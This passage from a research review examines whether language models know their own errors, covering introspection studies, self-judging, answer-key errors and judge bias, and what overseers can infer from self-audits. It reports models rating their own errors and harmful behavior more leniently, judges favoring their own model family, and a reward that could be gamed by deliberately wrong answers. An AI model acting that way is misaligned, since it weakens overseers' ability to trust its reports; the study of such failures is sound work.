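| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

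Seeing the test questions helped, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. Averaging again raises the 0.35, so it is fairer to compare a model's predictions with the behavior of each model separately. On average, those predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior.

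These results are better evidence about self-knowledge for behaviors that vary more between models. In the test of academic ability, the models did poorly in the same subjects, so only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. Even perfect self-knowledge would barely show up in those results. In one evaluation of whether agents follow policies, the model-specific share was about 97%, yet the models predicted their own behavior poorly. This failure is stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge, although the models were given only the start of each task and had to predict how a long interaction would unfold.

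There was some sign that models used information specific to themselves. When a model was given the exact questions, its predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behavior (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20) after accounting for other models' behavior. Blandfort and Pawar point out that this correlation could also come from reading the questions well.

Asking models about themselves biased the level of their answers, making them more flattering, but did not increase sensitivity. When models saw only a description of the situation, they predicted harmful behavior 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points.

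### Evidence for privileged self-knowledge

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its response. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If training data were all that mattered, the two should have predicted the first model's behavior about equally well.

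Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the result. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%, still well below Llama's accuracy on itself.

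Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to behave differently, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just repeating memorized facts about itself.

However, the advantage appeared only for simple features of short answers. The models couldn't predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, for instance. There was also no advantage for sycophancy, where Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

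Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model may internally compute the start of its answer and then use it to determine the feature it was asked about, which would explain why it fails on long responses. The MathBench models similarly solved a problem before answering whether they could, but they wrote the solution out in the text.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would draw on information an outsider lacks. But they argue that strong introspection also requires the model to represent its own internal states as such, which simulation doesn't show. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the possibility that differences between the two models, such as in their training data, produce an apparent self-advantage without introspection. Van Duijn and colleagues,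 who review this work, call the evidence mixed.

Newer results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but asked how changing a prompt would affect the answer. It found no self-advantage. Both models are small, though, and Binder and colleagues found an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in GPT-3.5, their weakest model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own explanations help predict its answers slightly better than other models' explanations do. In a typical case, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient. The first model's own explanations removed 30 to 36% of the prediction errors, depending on the model family. Explanations from other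 models that had given the same answer removed 28 to 33%. The advantage was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points and was statistically clear in all five families. But the other models' explanations were about nine-tenths as useful, so most of the benefit didn't depend on self-knowledge.

Self-knowledge can also be hard to detect when models find the same questions difficult. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. Classifiers that used another model's activity did about as well overall. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which left little room for the classifiers to differ. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, using the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual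 recall and none for mathematics.

Selecting those questions may exaggerate the advantage, because a classifier that has partly learned when the *other* model succeeds will be wrong on exactly these questions. Still, the result suggests that models have a little private information about what they can recall. However, the results from Moran and Whiting suggest that models mostly don't use it when they state their confidence.

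### Self-audits as ordinary evaluation

In most of these tests, the model makes a prediction before it answers, but in MirageBench it reread its finished response in a separate turn, alongside the facts about the user. It could see that those facts don't support "a sunny flat full of plants" without knowing anything about itself, just as it could if another model had written the sentence. It could also rank well by flagging more claims in home descriptions than in gift suggestions. Good ranking in a self-audit may therefore come from evaluating the response as the model would any other text.

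Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for this view in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge whether their own and each other's answers were right. When shown only the question, the two models predicted Llama's success about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.753 for Qwen and 0.747 for Llama. When they also saw Llama's answer, Qwen's AUROC was 0.875 and Llama's was 0.788. Qwen's better knowledge of the subject matter seems to have helped it much more than having written the answers helped Llama.

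Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models judge their own and one another's answers without extra training. Each row below is the model that gave the answers, each column is the judge, and bold figures are self-judgments.

| Answers from | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **0.633** | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | **0.695** | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
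| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | **0.717** | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model. Self-judgments average 0.685 and judgments of other models average 0.694, so the self-advantage is about −0.01, or effectively zero. This comparison also adjusts for good judges and for answers that are easy to judge, because every model appears once as judge and once as author among the self-judgments.

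A model may be more lenient toward its own answers without being better at ranking them. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models that process images check their own and each other's wrong answers to medical questions, without telling them which model had written each answer. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each model's errors were. All six models still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts half of another model's errors, these ratios correspond to accepting 70 to 90% of its own.

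One likely reason is that the checker repeats the original mistake. When models answered the question without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. But the comparison between models' own answers and those by other authors included only wrong answers. If models also accepted their own *right* answers more readily, part of the effect would come from a lower standard for their own work rather than a weaker ability to tell right from wrong.

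### What a swap test would show

A swap test would apply this design to the 12 MirageBench models by having each one audit responses from all 12. Researchers would first fix a single list of claims for each response, then hide which model wrote each response and analyze each type of task separately.

The full grid is needed because comparing a model's audits of itself with its audits of others can't show whether it is lenient toward itself. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking mathematical proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the smallest share of errors in its own work. Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's work.

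If the MirageBench models ranked other models' claims as well as their own, self-knowledge would not be needed to explain their good ranking. An overseer would then do better to use the most sensitive auditor for every model's output. If they ranked their own claims better, they would have some information that other auditors lack, but this might only be familiarity with their own style. Including close relatives of each model as auditors would help to check this, since a relative that did equally well would suggest that the advantage comes from similarity rather than introspection. If they ranked their own claims worse, the most likely explanation would be that they repeat their mistakes when checking their claims.

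The grid would also show how strict each auditor is, as a shared set of claims would. If Qwen3-8B was lenient only toward its own claims, using it to audit other models could still be reasonable.

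## How far can errors in the answer key change the result?

Every measure of self-grading needs a key showing which claims are wrong. The key usually comes from a program that compares answers with a reference list, or from another language model that judges the answers. Both make mistakes, and in one study these mistakes produced a perfect ranking of models, which largely disappeared once the author corrected the key.

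### A scorer that penalized long answers

This is the study in which Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with shared information. Four small open models answered 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven levels of output randomness, which gave 224,000 trials. A program marked an answer as right if it matched an accepted answer exactly or almost exactly.

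In the second version of the paper, Cacioli reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. These were the figures for TriviaQA:

| Model | Accuracy | Uncertainty removed by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B (base version) | 42.8% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 28% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 14% |

The rank correlation was −1.00, and Cacioli reported the same pattern on Natural Questions. A sensible explanation was that a weak model makes many obvious mistakes with low confidence, while a strong model's remaining errors are near misses that are harder to detect.

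But the program penalized long answers. If the accepted answer was a single name and the model replied with a full sentence containing it, the program marked the reply wrong because the two didn't match closely enough. It rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After correcting for this, Cacioli found that the correlation fell to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to zero on Natural Questions, and withdrew the claim.

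With four models, swapping two neighbors in a ranking is enough to change the correlation from −1.00 to −0.80. But a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.80 would occur by chance a third of the time, compared with 8% for a perfect correlation. The replication on Natural Questions was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same program had marked both sets.

The corrected key still contains errors. In a further check of 630 responses from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the new scorer rejected were right, and this share was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Some findings held after the correction. For example, Gemma-2 had the least informative confidence on both sets. But Cacioli warns against relying on small differences in the ranking.

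### Checking the errors by hand

Errors in the answer key matter more for accurate models, because a few such errors can make up a large share of the apparent mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and checked by hand every answer the automatic scorer had marked wrong.

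Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Sonnet's 12 were right answers that the key marked as wrong. In one case, a model correctly said that the tennis player Jimmy Connors had won eight Grand Slam titles, but the key listed ten. Correcting the key raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 90% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91%. Meyer and colleagues also dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries, which raised both figures by about another point. Marking a confident right answer as wrong makes a model look overconfident.

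This audit could only raise accuracy, because it didn't check the answers marked right. Any wrong answers the key had accepted would still count as correct.

The same study includes a rare test of confidence in individual claims within longer texts. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence score for each claim, and Sonnet checked them against Wikipedia. Sonnet labeled 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted, but a manual check overturned 15 of those labels. After the corrections, 83 claims were supported, five were false, and 12 were neither supported nor contradicted by Wikipedia.

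The AUROC2 was 0.884, but with only five false claims, changing the confidence of one could move it by up to 0.2. Meyer and colleagues rightly call the figure descriptive. The 15 overturned labels are the more useful finding, because they show that the automatic key was wrong on three-quarters of the claims it marked false.

### Random errors pull AUROC2 toward 0.5

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 80 right and 20 wrong, and has an AUROC2 of 0.90. The key mislabels a random tenth of each group, so it marks eight right claims as wrong and two wrong claims as right. We then compare the 74 claims marked right with the 26 marked wrong, but many of these pairs don't contain what the labels say:

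| Claim marked right is really | Claim marked wrong is really | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1,296 | 0.90 |
| Right | Right | 576 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 36 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 0.10 |

When both claims in a pair are right, they are equally likely to come in either order, so those pairs score 0.50 on average. The average over all 1,924 pairs is 0.77, compared with the true 0.90.

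Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simple formula for random errors at a rate p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With a random error rate p of 10%, the formula gives 0.82 for a true AUROC2 of 0.90. The formula is exact only if half the claims are right. When most claims are right, even a low error rate puts many right claims among the few marked wrong, which lowers the score further. With the same error rate and true AUROC2, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 0.77, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 0.63.

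Random errors are fairly harmless when a researcher compares several confidence signals on the same answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors unrelated to the signals pull every signal's AUROC toward 0.5 without changing their expected order. But when a researcher compares models with different accuracies, random errors alone could make the more accurate models look worse at judging their own answers.

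The grading errors in Cacioli's study probably weren't random, at least for Mistral. Removing random errors should have raised its score, but on history questions the share of uncertainty that its confidence removed fell from 31% to 19%. It fell by similar amounts in the other three subjects that both versions report, while the other models' scores changed by at most about 2 points. Mistral probably gave the longest answers, and it probably tended to have low confidence in the right answers that the program rejected. Marking those answers as wrong would make its confidence look more informative than it was.

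Santilli and colleagues call it mutual bias when the same feature affects both the confidence signal and the errors in the answer key. They compared eight confidence methods under seven ways of scoring answers. When the scorer measured overlap in wording, answer length used as a confidence score did about as well as methods designed to estimate confidence. When a language model judged the answers, length ranked last.

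### Errors that differ between models

For a comparison of overall error rates, what matters is whether the key is harsher on some models than on others. In this invented example, self-reports put four models in exactly the right order:

| Model | Self-reported rate | True error rate | Judge's error in points | Judged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 34% | +6 | 40% |
| B | 30% | 36% | +2 | 38% |
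| C | 40% | 38% | −2 | 36% |
| D | 50% | 40% | −6 | 34% |

The true correlation is +1, but the measured one is −1. The judge might be biased toward model D's cautious style, for example, and accept too many of that model's claims. If we swapped the true and judged rates, the same kind of error would hide a real reversal. A check that pooled claims from all four models would show no bias, because the judge's errors average to zero.

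Small errors can change the result because the true rates are close together, as the judged rates in MirageBench are. If the judge used by Sun and colleagues were 5 points too harsh on the four models with the lowest self-reported rates and accurate on the other eight, correcting the error would change the rank correlation from −0.60 to −0.10.

There is no evidence that the judge made this error, but the human check doesn't rule it out. If the 400 checked claims were spread evenly across the models, about 133 came from those four. The person and the judge disagreed on whether the claim was supported in 5% of cases, so the estimated difference in the judge's harshness between the two groups of models would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Even with results for each model, the check could only just detect a difference of 5 points.

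### What judges prefer

Some known biases would counteract the reversal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used single models as judges, treating each one's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

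If the MirageBench judge was also too lenient with weaker models, the true error rates of Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini would be even higher than measured, and the reversal would be stronger. But that judge was given the facts about the user, so shared gaps in knowledge should affect its grades less.

Judges may favor related models partly because those models' text is more familiar to them. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own model family as to other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated favoritism by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

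They also show that favoritism is easy to mismeasure. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi look unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. Comparing different judges' support for the same family gave both a bias of 7.6 points.

Not every judge shows this favoritism. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias in *Play Favorites*, and *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful self-preference when three judges marked short answers. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), neither of two judges consistently favored its own family, but the Gemini judge was generally more lenient than the GPT judge. Favoritism can probably affect a label more when the label is a matter of opinion, such as whether a claim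 is a reasonable inference or a stereotype.

Judges can also be swayed by a response's length or style. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared how strongly judges and people prefer longer responses. Compared with people's, the preference was about 11 points stronger in GPT-4o-mini and 10 points stronger in Llama-3.3-70B, but 2 points weaker in two small models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were prone to several. Since models' responses differ in length and style, these preferences can produce differences in the models' judged error rates.

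### Twelve models from seven families

Even with a perfect answer key, the 12 MirageBench models would provide less evidence than 12 independent models, because some share a developer. Three come from OpenAI and two each from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). If OpenAI trained all its models to flag freely and stay close to the facts, its three models together would be little more than one piece of evidence that strict models invent less.

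The 12 models include six pairs from the same family. If the models in each pair correlate at r on both self-reported and judged rates, the 12 provide about as much information about the correlation between those rates as 12/(1 + r²) independent models would. If r is 0.7, that is about eight models. A correlation of −0.60 would occur by chance about one time in eight with eight independent models, compared with one in 23 with 12.

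The actual loss may be smaller, because models from the same family often differ a lot in this sample. Qwen3-8B reported a rate of 13%, for example, and Qwen3.6-plus 45%. Resampling whole families instead of single models widened the interval that Sun and colleagues report only slightly, from 0.96 to 1.01. But seven families are too few to estimate this well, and models from different companies may also be related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

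### Checks that would help

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with several judges from different developers and report each judge's correlation. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that averaging results over four judges roughly halved the variation in measured AUROC. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second judge from the same family corrected some of the first judge's errors, but one from another family did better on three of four kinds of bias.

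More judges can't remove mistakes that they share, though. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared them with 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the number of independent votes was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

With the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent votes. The nine-judge panel beat its best member on only one of three data sets, by a negligible 0.2 points. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, in the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If −0.60 held with three judges, that would be good evidence against favoritism by one of them, but much weaker evidence against a shared preference for certain styles.

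As a second check, researchers could give the model and the judges the same list of claims for each response, as in the swap test. They could then also calculate AUROC2 for single claims.

Finally, people should label claims from every model, including claims that the judge accepted, without knowing which model wrote them. If people and the judge disagree on about 5% of claims, 500 labels per model would give the judge's net error with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Twelve models would need 6,000 labels, 15 times as many as Sun and colleagues collected. A smaller first step would be to label claims from the models that contribute most to the result, such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini.

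*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, comes closer to this standard. One of its authors checked 420 items without seeing the automatic scores, including all 220 in the experiment where models differed most. Correcting the one genuine labeling error changed the main result only from 0.170 to 0.161. Five people then labeled 600 items independently, and all five agreed on 85.5% of them.

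## Can prompting or training improve sensitivity, or only bias?

Training can improve sensitivity, at least on short trivia questions. Recalibrating all of a model's claims with one rule can't. A model that starts flagging more of its errors may have become better at spotting them, or it may just be flagging more of everything. We can distinguish the two only by measuring the flag false-alarm rate, the share of sound claims the model flags. That measurement is missing for the best-known prompting tricks.

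### Recalibration on labeled data

Recalibrating a model means checking a sample of its claims and fitting a rule that converts each score into the share of claims with that score that were right. This can remove most of the bias, but a strictly increasing rule doesn't change AUROC2, as the earlier proof showed. Park and colleagues don't count such repairs as better metacognition, because the model itself stays the same.

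Flags can be recalibrated too. Rearranging the earlier formula for a self-reported rate gives

π = (R − F) / (H − F).

Suppose a labeled sample shows that the lenient model from the earlier example flags 44% of its wrong claims (H) and 5% of its sound ones (F). If it flags 24% of a new batch, its estimated error rate is (24 − 5)/(44 − 5), or 49%. For the strict model, the same calculation gives (49 − 30)/(84 − 30), or 35%. The two models are now ranked correctly, so recalibrating each model separately can correct a comparison between models. This requires H and F to be the same in the new batch, and a change of task could alter both.

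A separate rule for each task could also reorder a model's claims, for instance by lowering its confidence in every home description. That might raise the pooled AUROC2, but the extra information would come from the person who knows which task each claim belongs to. The ranking within each task would stay the same.

Training that rewards calibrated confidence could in principle do more, because the Brier score rewards resolution as well as reliability. But in the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3-8B's calibration improved and its AUROC2 didn't. This may be because an overconfident model can earn a lot of the reward just by lowering all its confidence ratings.

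### Changing the scale or the sampling temperature

An easier approach is to change the scale on which models state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on exam questions, grade-school math and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 to 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those answers were right.

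They then tried other scales, adding a seventh model, and measured sensitivity with a version of meta-d′:

| Scale | Average meta-d′ |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 |

All seven models did better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. This could be a real gain, since models spread their answers more evenly on the shorter scale, which means fewer ties. On exam questions, GPT-5.2's scores were as varied as about three equally common values on the 0–100 scale, and about seven on the 0–20 scale.

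However, the measure can't rule out a threshold effect. Although it is called meta-d′, it is a type-2 d′, with "high confidence" defined as more than 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. Dai and Wang also found that a scale from 60 to 100 lowered every model's score, for example from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2. But with the 90% cut-off, an answer of 95 counts as high confidence on the 0–100 scale and low confidence on the 60–100 scale. A model that gave exactly the same numbers on both scales would therefore get a different "meta-d′" but the same AUROC2. Dai and Wang report AUROC2 only for the 0–100 scale.

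Some of the published figures also conflict. In the breakdown by question set, about 60% of Gemini's wrong answers had a score of 100, and no right answer can score higher. Its AUROC2 could then be at most about 0.62, but the reported value is 0.79. Other studies also find clustering on round numbers, but the rise from 1.51 to 1.59 is too small and uncertain to establish a gain.

A higher AUROC2 isn't always an improvement. Cacioli raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.1 to 2.0. AUROC2 computed from token probabilities rose by 0.07 to 0.15 in all six combinations of model and question set, and the threshold also moved. But the models got more questions wrong, and the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-8B fell from 59% to 34% on one question set. Cacioli attributes the higher AUROC2 to a wider spread of token probabilities, not to better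 knowledge. High temperatures probably also add errors containing unlikely words, which are easy to detect from token probabilities.

### Training models to know what they know

Park and colleagues trained five small open models on trivia questions. Each model answered a question in one conversation and, in a separate one, said yes or no to "Do you know the answer to the following question?" It earned one point for a right answer and one point if its yes or no matched whether its answer was right. Without the point for right answers, a model could score well by answering wrongly on purpose and always saying no.

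Because the two replies come from separate conversations, the researchers used an evolution strategy instead of ordinary gradient training. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and moved the model's weights toward those of the copies that scored best.

Type-2 d′ rose in all five models. If we treat "no" as a flag, the published rates also let us work out how often each model flagged its right and wrong answers:

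| Model | Right answers flagged, before → after | Wrong answers flagged, before → after | Type-2 d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42% → 42% | 50% → 77% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77% → 29% | 85% → 69% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% → 19% | 76% → 53% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Gemma3 4B | 80% → 31% | 81% → 67% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 83% → 27% | 88% → 61% | 0.20 → 0.89 |

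The smallest Qwen model gives the clearest evidence of improved sensitivity. It flagged many more of its wrong answers but no more of its right ones, while its accuracy hardly changed (43% before, 42% after). A lower threshold for flagging can't explain this, because it would have led the model to flag more right answers too.

The other four models flagged fewer of their wrong answers after training, but they also flagged fewer of their right answers, so the drop in flagged errors does not mean they became worse at self-assessment. The reward explains the shift in threshold, because a model gets the most reward by answering yes whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and these four had initially answered no to most questions.

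AUROC2 supports the result. It reached about 0.75 in all three Qwen models, up from 0.60 in the 3B version.

Park and colleagues tested whether the skill carries over to new tasks, and they report gains on other question sets and in other languages. They also tried a prompt the models hadn't seen in training, which told them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. In the 3B Qwen model, agreement between these replies and the model's actual knowledge rose from 60% to 78%. This is encouraging, but a model that is often wrong can also raise agreement just by saying "I don't know" more often.

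The most ambitious test used facts about fictional events. The researchers taught some of these facts to the smallest Qwen model, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its type-2 d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model uses its own knowledge rather than familiar wording.

The other figures in the same table undermine this apparent gain. The model answered 51.1% of the questions correctly, so saying "no" every time would have matched its results on 48.9% of them, and its reported match rate was 49.0%. A type-2 d′ of 0.65 is compatible with that rate only if the model said "yes" on fewer than one question in a thousand. Unless the table contains an error, the gain depends on very few answers.

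So sensitivity on trivia did improve, but it is less clear why. The models judged questions, not finished claims, and might just have become better at recognizing questions that are hard for any model. The pairwise test that Moran and Whiting used would help settle this.

### Relabeling errors and adding "Wait"

Models often fail to correct mistakes in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models without reasoning training by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportional drop in success when the error is the model's own. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20% of the time when it is in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot across the 14 models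 was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. On grade-school math, the average share of correct final answers rose from 18% to 80%. A model can't achieve this just by doubting everything, because it also has to find the right answer. The models therefore had an unused ability to correct errors.

But every test item contained an error, so the study doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Most of the errors were also planted. Three small models corrected only about 4 to 11% of their own errors when those errors were presented as the user's.

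Tsui also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples rich in self-correction. On the same math set, the model's success rate rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 65% to 56% when the error was in the user's message. Here too, the test included no error-free text.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's own reasoning, then asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the model's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

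For Qwen2.5-72B on math, presenting the claim as a memory raised the rate from 17% to 70%. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised it only to 23%, so the memory label had a much larger effect than repetition.

This study doesn't report a false-alarm rate either, so its results can't show whether relabeling improved sensitivity or only moved the threshold. If Qwen2.5-72B rejected 5% of sound claims both before and after relabeling, its type-2 d′ rose from 0.68 to 2.17. If that rate rose from 5% to 44%, its type-2 d′ stayed at 0.68 and only the threshold moved.

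Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test sound claims, but think false corrections are unlikely because models adopted wrong claims from outside sources at most 3.3% of the time. That doesn't follow, because a model that rejected everything labeled as a memory would also adopt very few wrong claims.

Relabeling didn't significantly change how often the final answer was right. Qwen2.5-72B got 77% right without relabeling and 80% with the memory label, so it was often working out the right value without mentioning the error. This suggests that relabeling mainly made the model more likely to report errors it could already correct. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain mistakes weren't enough, producing rejection rates of only 0 to 23%. A lower threshold for reporting errors specifically in text that seems to come from elsewhere would fit both results.

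The missing experiment is simple: relabel sound claims from the same reasoning and count how many the model rejects.

### Agreement across repeated samples

For some models, stated confidence carries almost no information about whether an answer is correct. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small Apple model that runs on users' devices and that outside developers can build into their apps. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and its AUROC2 was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier given 15 visible features of each answer, such as its length and hedging, reached only 0.55.

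Pandey and colleagues then asked the model each question five times and measured how well the answers agreed:

| Signal | AUROC2, trivia | AUROC2, grade-school math |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Response length | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Agreement was the only signal that worked well on both tasks, although length was somewhat informative in math.

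They also used agreement to decide when to withhold an answer. In a test on 103 factual questions, confident wrong answers fell from 57% of the total to 5%, and accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 43% to 83%. These figures imply that the system withheld 54 of 59 wrong answers (92%), but also 20 of 44 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 45%. Agreement is a much better signal than stated confidence, but part of the fall in errors comes from using a strict threshold.

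On questions with a false premise, confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%. None of those questions had a valid answer, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from that result.

Repeated sampling takes about five times as much computation, and it can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In a task like MirageBench's, an invented pet might change from one response to the next, but a stereotype about a software engineer's "modern" apartment could easily recur.

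### Sensitivity or threshold?

| Intervention | False-alarm rate on sound material | Best reading of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One recalibration rule per model | Changes only with the threshold | Repairs bias only |
| Rewarding good Brier scores | Not needed, since AUROC2 was measured | Better calibration, no gain in sensitivity |
| Confidence scale of 0–20 | Not given | Possible small gain in sensitivity |
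| Self-knowledge training | Recoverable from published rates | Clear gain in sensitivity on trivia |
| Relabeling the source of a claim | Not tested | More flags, probably a lower threshold |
| Adding "Wait" | Not tested | More corrections, unknown effect on sound text |
| Agreement among five samples | 45% in one test | A more sensitive signal, but not better self-grading |

Training has produced one clear gain in sensitivity, on yes-or-no judgments about trivia questions. It is not yet known whether similar training would help a model pick out the invented claims in a letter or a dating profile.

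## What may an overseer conclude from each measurement?

Whether a self-audit is useful to an overseer depends on the decision it is meant to inform. The table lists five common decisions and which evidence does and doesn't support each one.

| Decision | Supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| Which claims to check first | AUROC2 within one model and one type of task | Calibration error, self-reported error rate |
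| When to withhold an answer | Shares of right and wrong answers withheld at the chosen cut-off | AUROC2 alone |
| How many errors a model makes | A random sample of labeled claims | Self-reported error rate, share of errors among flagged claims |
| Which of two models to deploy | Labeled samples from both models | Comparing their self-reported error rates |
| Whether a new version is better | Labeled samples from both versions | A change in the self-reported error rate |

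### Which claims to check first

An overseer who can check only some of a model's claims wants the wrong ones near the top of the list to check. How well the model's confidence ratings put them there depends on sensitivity, not bias, so AUROC2 is the right measure, provided it was computed on the same type of task.

If the model gives labels instead of scores, its threshold determines how long the list is. The lenient and strict models from the earlier example are equally good at judging their own claims, but their flags look very different:

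| Per 1,000 claims | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 480 | 360 |
| Flagged claims | 238 | 493 |
| Flagged claims that are wrong | 89% | 61% |
| Wrong claims the model misses | 56% | 16% |
| Unflagged claims that are wrong | 35% | 12% |

The lenient model's flags seem more reliable, since 89% of them are correct. But it misses 56% of its errors, and about a third of its unflagged claims are wrong.

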